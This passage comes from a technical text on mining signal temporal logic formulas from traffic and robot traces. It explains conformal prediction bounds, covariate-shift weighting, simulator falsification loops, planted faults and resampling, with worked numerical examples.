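Assigning whole drives to one set or the other prevents this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, similarly grouped all segments of robot arm recordings that shared any frames before splitting the data, so no frame appeared in two sets. For traffic, holding out whole sites is better still, because vehicles at one site share the same road, traffic and camera errors.

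The test should also evaluate the formula itself, not just a classifier built from it. Wang and colleagues learned one formula for each of 12 robot tasks. Each trace was meant to satisfy its own task's formula and violate the other eleven, and the classifier assigned it to the task whose pattern it matched most closely. The classifier labelled 89.5% of the test traces correctly, but only 57% matched their own task's pattern exactly. For one task, rotating an object, the formula's height threshold was slightly outside the range of the recorded movements. None of that task's test traces satisfied the formula, but the classifier still recognised 71% of them.

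### What a tight threshold promises

Suppose a miner fits p in G[0,5] (d ≥ p) to n traces, and then one more trace arrives. The new trace violates the formula only if its closest approach is smaller than all the others. If the n + 1 traces are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then each is equally likely to have the smallest value. The probability of a violation is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% when n = 99.

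A similar argument works for a template with k thresholds. If the template is fitted to all n + 1 traces, each threshold is as strict as the data allow, so a single trace is enough to determine it, and at most k traces determine all of them. Leaving out any other trace wouldn't change the formula, so that trace satisfies the formula mined from the rest. The new trace is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it violates the formula mined from the other n with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 24 thresholds, as many as in the largest TeLEx test, and 99 traces, the bound is 24%.

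The argument requires the user to choose the template before seeing the traces. If the miner also uses the traces to choose among thousands of structures, leaving out one trace could change which one it chooses, and the bound no longer applies.

Even when it applies, the 1% bound is an average over all the sets of 99 traces that someone might have collected. If the traces are independent, about one set in 20 gives a threshold that more than 3% of later traces violate. The bound also covers only the next trace. Among n old traces and m new ones, the closest approach is equally likely to be in any of them, so the chance that at least one new trace violates the formula is m/(n + m) if there are no ties. This chance is 50% for the next 99 traces and 99% for the next 10,000. A fleet that uses the tight formula as a monitor is therefore likely to get alarms even if nobody's driving changes.

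### No violations in 3,000 traces

Held-out traces bound the violation rate of the particular formula a miner has returned. If a fraction r of all traces violate it, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent traces is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So if n traces contain no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. A few violations raise the limit only moderately.

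| Violations in 3,000 independent traces | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |

A violation rate of 0.1% per trace can still mean frequent violations. At 13.6 seconds per trace, the median in highD, it equals one violation every 3.8 hours of driving.

The traces also have to be independent. If 3,000 windows come from 60 recordings and a traffic jam affects all the windows in a recording, there may be only 60 independent samples. The safe conclusion would then be that fewer than about 5% of recordings contain a violation.

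If the test traces are labelled, missed violations and false alarms need separate limits. *Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, which mines formulas from heart recordings, treats the two kinds of mistake as separate objectives. Suppose a formula accepts all 3,000 acceptable traces in a test set and rejects all 20 dangerous ones. Its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%, but it could still miss up to 14% of dangerous traces, because 20 examples are too few to reliably reveal a rare mistake.

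Without labels, we can bound only how often driving violates the formula. If every recorded driver follows 10 m behind the next car at 30 m/s, the formula "the gap is always at least 8 m" will pass on all 3,000 traces, even though each driver has only a third of a second to react. More recordings of the same drivers would lower the upper bound on the violation rate but would not show that an 8 m gap is safe.

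### Choosing the error rate with conformal prediction

A tight threshold depends on the most extreme trace. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold based on an error rate the user chooses. It needs a calibration set of traces that were not used to choose the formula's structure.

For a minimum gap, we sort the closest approaches of the n calibration traces from smallest to largest. To allow an error rate α, we take the value at position α(n + 1), rounded down. By the same argument about equally likely orders, the next trace's closest approach falls below that value with probability at most α. The table uses the ten closest approaches from the earlier one-class example: 3, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20 m.

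| Permitted error rate | Position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 15 m |
| 20% | 2 | 14 m |
| 10% | 1 | 3 m |
| 5% | 0 | None |

At an error rate of 10%, the method returns the tight formula. Ten traces are too few to guarantee a 5% error rate, so the method returns no threshold at that rate. Guaranteeing a 1% error rate requires at least 99 traces.

*Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2025) combines a formula search with conformal prediction and tests the method on simulated trajectories. Under mild statistical assumptions, the method guarantees that formulas learned from a finite set of trajectories also describe future ones correctly. Calibration is useful after such a search because the search can overfit its training data and produce a formula that too many new trajectories violate. Conformal guarantees hold on average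 over many calibration and test sets, so the error rate in a single test can be slightly above the target.

The guarantee alone doesn't make a formula useful, since the formula "true" holds for every future trajectory. A miner also has to favour formulas that rule some trajectories out.

### Guarantees for labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, criticise the method of Soroka and colleagues for handling only simple predicates. They use labelled traces and TLINet, a neural network that learns whole formulas. For each new trace, their method returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The set {acceptable} is a clear answer, while {acceptable, unacceptable} means that the formula doesn't determine the label at that level of confidence.

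To build these sets, the method scores how badly a label fits a trace. The score is 0 if the robustness has the right sign and is outside a margin around zero, 1 if it is inside the margin, and a large number if it is outside the margin with the wrong sign. A label's p-value is roughly the share of calibration traces whose correct label fits at least as badly. The set contains every label whose p-value is above α. Li and colleagues also use a smooth version of the p-values during training to raise the correct label's p-value and lower the wrong label's.

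The method was tested on two simulated robot-arm tasks with 2,000 trajectories each, 400 of them for testing. In the first task, the arm has to put a block into a basket. The misclassification rate fell from 1.25% with ordinary training to 0.5% with the method, a difference of only three trajectories. In the second task, the arm has to put in block A and then block B, and the rate fell from 5.4% to 2.2%.

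The formula for the second task requires only that block A stay inside a certain rectangle during the later part of the run, and doesn't mention block B. Li and colleagues consider it simplified but sufficient, and it is nearly sufficient for classifying these trajectories. It would be wrong as a requirement, because a robot that puts A in the basket and drops B on the floor satisfies it. The conformal guarantee remains valid because it covers the labels of similar trajectories, not the content of the formula.

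An overall guarantee can also hide poor results for a single class, just as overall accuracy can. In Wang and colleagues' test on synthetic data with seven classes, a common threshold with a 90% target produced prediction sets that contained the correct label for only 46% of the traces in one class. A separate threshold for each class raised this to 87%. Chance could explain the remaining shortfall, since there were only about 300 calibration traces per class.

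For driving, separate thresholds would mean calibrating on unsafe traces alone. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of them are missed requires at least 99 unsafe calibration traces, however many safe ones there are.

*From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, tested on mobile-network data, that mines several formulas and discards those that are too complex or too similar to earlier ones. It guarantees that, with high probability, at least one formula in the final set reaches a target accuracy. A reviewer still can't assume that any particular formula in the set is accurate.

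### When the traffic changes

Exchangeability fails when a formula mined on one road is used on another. The change is a covariate shift if some traces become more or less common but any given trace would keep its label. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each calibration trace by how common such traces are on the new road, divided by how common they were in the original data.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration traces come from free-flowing traffic and 10 from congestion, but half the traffic on the new road is congested. Each free-flow trace gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each congested trace gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If three congested traces and no free-flow traces violate a formula, weighting raises the violation rate from 3% to 15%.

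The correction makes the estimate less certain, because much of the result now depends on ten traces. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 36, so the 100 traces give an estimate about as certain as 36 traces from the new road would.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to mined formulas in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. They first train TLINet on the original data, then adjust the formula using a small dataset from the new conditions and calibrate it with weighted traces from the original conditions. The true weights are unknown, so they estimate them by comparing a trace's distance to its nearest neighbours in the two datasets. The estimate raises the ratio of these distances to the power of the number of dimensions, so with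 ten dimensions, a 20% difference in distance changes the weight by a factor of about six. They limit extreme weights to keep the method stable, but the formal guarantee requires the true weights.

Wang and colleagues used the naval data and a robot-arm task, not traffic. Their error table appears to mix fractions with percentages. If the figures for the new conditions are fractions, the adjusted formulas misclassified 7% of the ships and 1.5% of the robot trajectories, compared with 5% and 1.25% for formulas trained directly on data from those conditions. Weighted and ordinary calibration gave almost identical results. They suggest that adjusting the formula had already removed most of the mismatch, so the experiment is little evidence of whether the weights would help after a larger shift.

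Two assumptions are especially doubtful for driving data. The first is that the original data include every kind of trace that occurs in the new conditions. Reweighting dry-road traces cannot produce recordings of skidding. The second is that the correct label for a given trace is the same in both conditions. This fails if the traces contain no signal for rain, because the same trace can then be safe on a dry road and unsafe on a wet one, as in the earlier braking example.

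### Searching a simulator for violations

A simulator can produce the traces that a fixed dataset lacks. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, built a miner around this. The user supplies a simulation model and a template, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Fit the template's parameters so that the formula is tight for all the traces collected so far.
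2. Search for an input that makes the model violate the formula, by looking for the lowest robustness. This search is called falsification.
3. If the search finds a violation, add that trace to the collection and return to step 1. Otherwise, return the formula.

For instance, if a car reaches 130 mph in the first simulations, the program proposes 130 mph as the car's top speed. If the search then finds an input that takes the car to 148 mph, the program raises the proposed top speed to 148 mph and searches again.

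Jin and colleagues tried the loop on a model of a car with an automatic transmission, using two search tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach.

| Mined statement | S-TaLiRo | Simulations | Breach | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and engine speed always stay below | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 255 | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 496 |
| The car can't reach 100 mph within | 12.2 s | 18,284 | 12.2 s | 411 |
| After shifting into second gear, the car stays there for at least | 1.79 s | 130 | 0.10 s | 1,015 |

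The last row shows that failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a formula. With S-TaLiRo, the loop spent more than five hours on falsification and returned a minimum of 1.79 seconds in second gear. Breach found a run in which the car left second gear after about 0.1 seconds, so that formula was false. Gears are difficult for such searches because the robustness doesn't change gradually as the model gets closer to shifting too early. Jin and colleagues found this run after they switched Breach to random sampling and restricted the inputs, for example by ruling out braking and accelerating at the same time. They caution that these changes make the comparison between the tools unfair.

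No algorithm can decide for every model of this kind whether a violation exists. A search also covers only the inputs that its generator can produce. Even among those inputs, if one in 100,000 causes a violation, 1,000 random simulations have a 99% chance of missing it. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to choose the next simulation and reduce the number needed. A more efficient search is less likely to miss a violation, but it still can't rule one out.

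The loop can help engineers find faults as well as limits. If they suspect that a signal sometimes oscillates strongly, Jin and colleagues suggest mining the opposite statement, that the signal settles to a steady value within some time. Each new fit allows for the behaviour found so far, so the search must look for something worse. Jin and colleagues also applied mining to an industrial model, with over 4,000 blocks, of the controller for a diesel engine's air supply. The inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and the output was the pressure in the intake manifold. Mining exposed a bug, which a designer confirmed. The researchers withheld the mined values for commercial reasons.

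### How the loop can hide a fault

The designer's confirmation mattered because the loop can't detect a fault on its own. In the transmission example, Jin and colleagues supposed that an engineer wanted the car to stay at or below 120 mph and the engine at or below 4,500 rpm. The model broke both limits. The loop treated those runs as new data and loosened the formula until it allowed 155 mph and 4,858 rpm. A later version of the model that reached 150 mph would satisfy the mined formula but break the intended limit.

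*Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* calls formulas extracted from simulations "de facto" specifications, which an engineer then refines into requirements. The engineer can do this by inspecting each violation before the program adds it to the traces. If the run shows acceptable behaviour, the formula was too strict and the program should refit it. If the run shows a fault, the engineer should fix the model and keep the formula.

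When a formula is mined from recorded traffic, violations found in simulation must also be checked for realism, because a simulator can produce physically impossible motion. For example, a simulated run might violate a mined minimum gap because the car ahead stops instantly. Such a violation is not evidence of whether drivers keep the gap.

### Planting faults

Engineers can check whether a formula detects faults by adding known ones to recordings or simulations. For example, the formula G(d < 15 → F[0,1] brake) requires braking within one second whenever the gap d is below 15 m. If drivers start braking between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds after the gap falls below 15 m, with every delay in that range equally likely, then delaying each brake signal by half a second pushes 62.5% of the traces past the one-second limit, and the formula detects the fault in those traces. If the engineers instead make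 the brakes half as strong, the formula detects none of the faults because it has no condition on deceleration.

Adding faults lets engineers measure how many violations a formula misses without waiting for accidents, but only for faults that somebody thought of. The result also depends on whether they add the fault before or after mining. If they add a braking delay to the traces before mining and leave the time bound for the miner to set, the miner will return a bound of 1.5 seconds instead of 1 second, and the faulty traces will satisfy the formula.

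### Resampling the recordings

A formula that changes completely when a few recordings are missing deserves little trust. To test for this, researchers can draw a new dataset of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, then mine it and compare the resulting formulas. They should resample whole drives for the same reason they should split the data by drive.

In the example with ten closest approaches, each resample has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of leaving out the 3 m recording. The tight threshold then jumps from 3 m to at least 14 m, which shows that it depends on a single trace. But resampling can't produce a gap below 3 m, so it understates the uncertainty about smaller gaps, which matter most for safety.

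The same comparison can show that a formula's structure is unstable, as when ten runs of the I-80 search returned ten different formulas. Published formulas for the naval data can be compared only roughly, because they come from different algorithms and partly different training data. The table gives the main conditions, with times in steps, for three of those listed in the covariate-shift paper by Wang and colleagues.

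| Method | x must at some point be | y must always be |
|---|---|---|
| TLINet, adjusted for the shift | At most 38.6, in steps 25–26 | At least 24.1, in steps 11–12 |
| TLINet | Below 25.9, in steps 55–60 | Above 23.8, in steps 0–16 |
| Boosted decision trees | Below 30.9, in steps 28–53 | Above 21.3, in steps 2–26 |

All three formulas require y to stay above a value between 21 and 24 early in the voyage, close to ROGE's 22.46. The limits on x vary much more, but they fall as the time windows get later, so they may describe the same approach to the harbour at different moments. A reviewer could reasonably trust the order of events but be wary of the exact numbers. Even complete agreement between the formulas would not rule out an error that all the recordings share, such as one caused by NGSIM's overlapping camera views.

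### Trying another road or country

Testing a formula on another road shows whether it describes more than the recording site. Researchers should first evaluate it there without changing any numbers, then refit it and see which thresholds change. For example, the truck classifier from highD requires a truck on a clear road to settle at or below 98.95 km/h, so it would reject trucks on a motorway where they cruise at 105 km/h. Refitting would probably correct the threshold, and the template could still be useful.

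A structural mistake is more serious. A formula mined from recordings of one motorway might depend on a lane layout that is different elsewhere, and more recordings of the same motorway wouldn't reveal that dependence. The cliff game that Kouteili and colleagues used has the same problem.

If a formula mined from highD fails on NGSIM, the reason could be the different country, cameras, processing or amount of congestion. Comparing sites within highD removes some of these differences, because the same drone and software produced all the tracks. But highD has only six sites. If they were exchangeable with a seventh, a minimum gap fitted tightly to all six could still fail there with a probability of up to one in seven, even though the dataset contains 110,000 vehicles.
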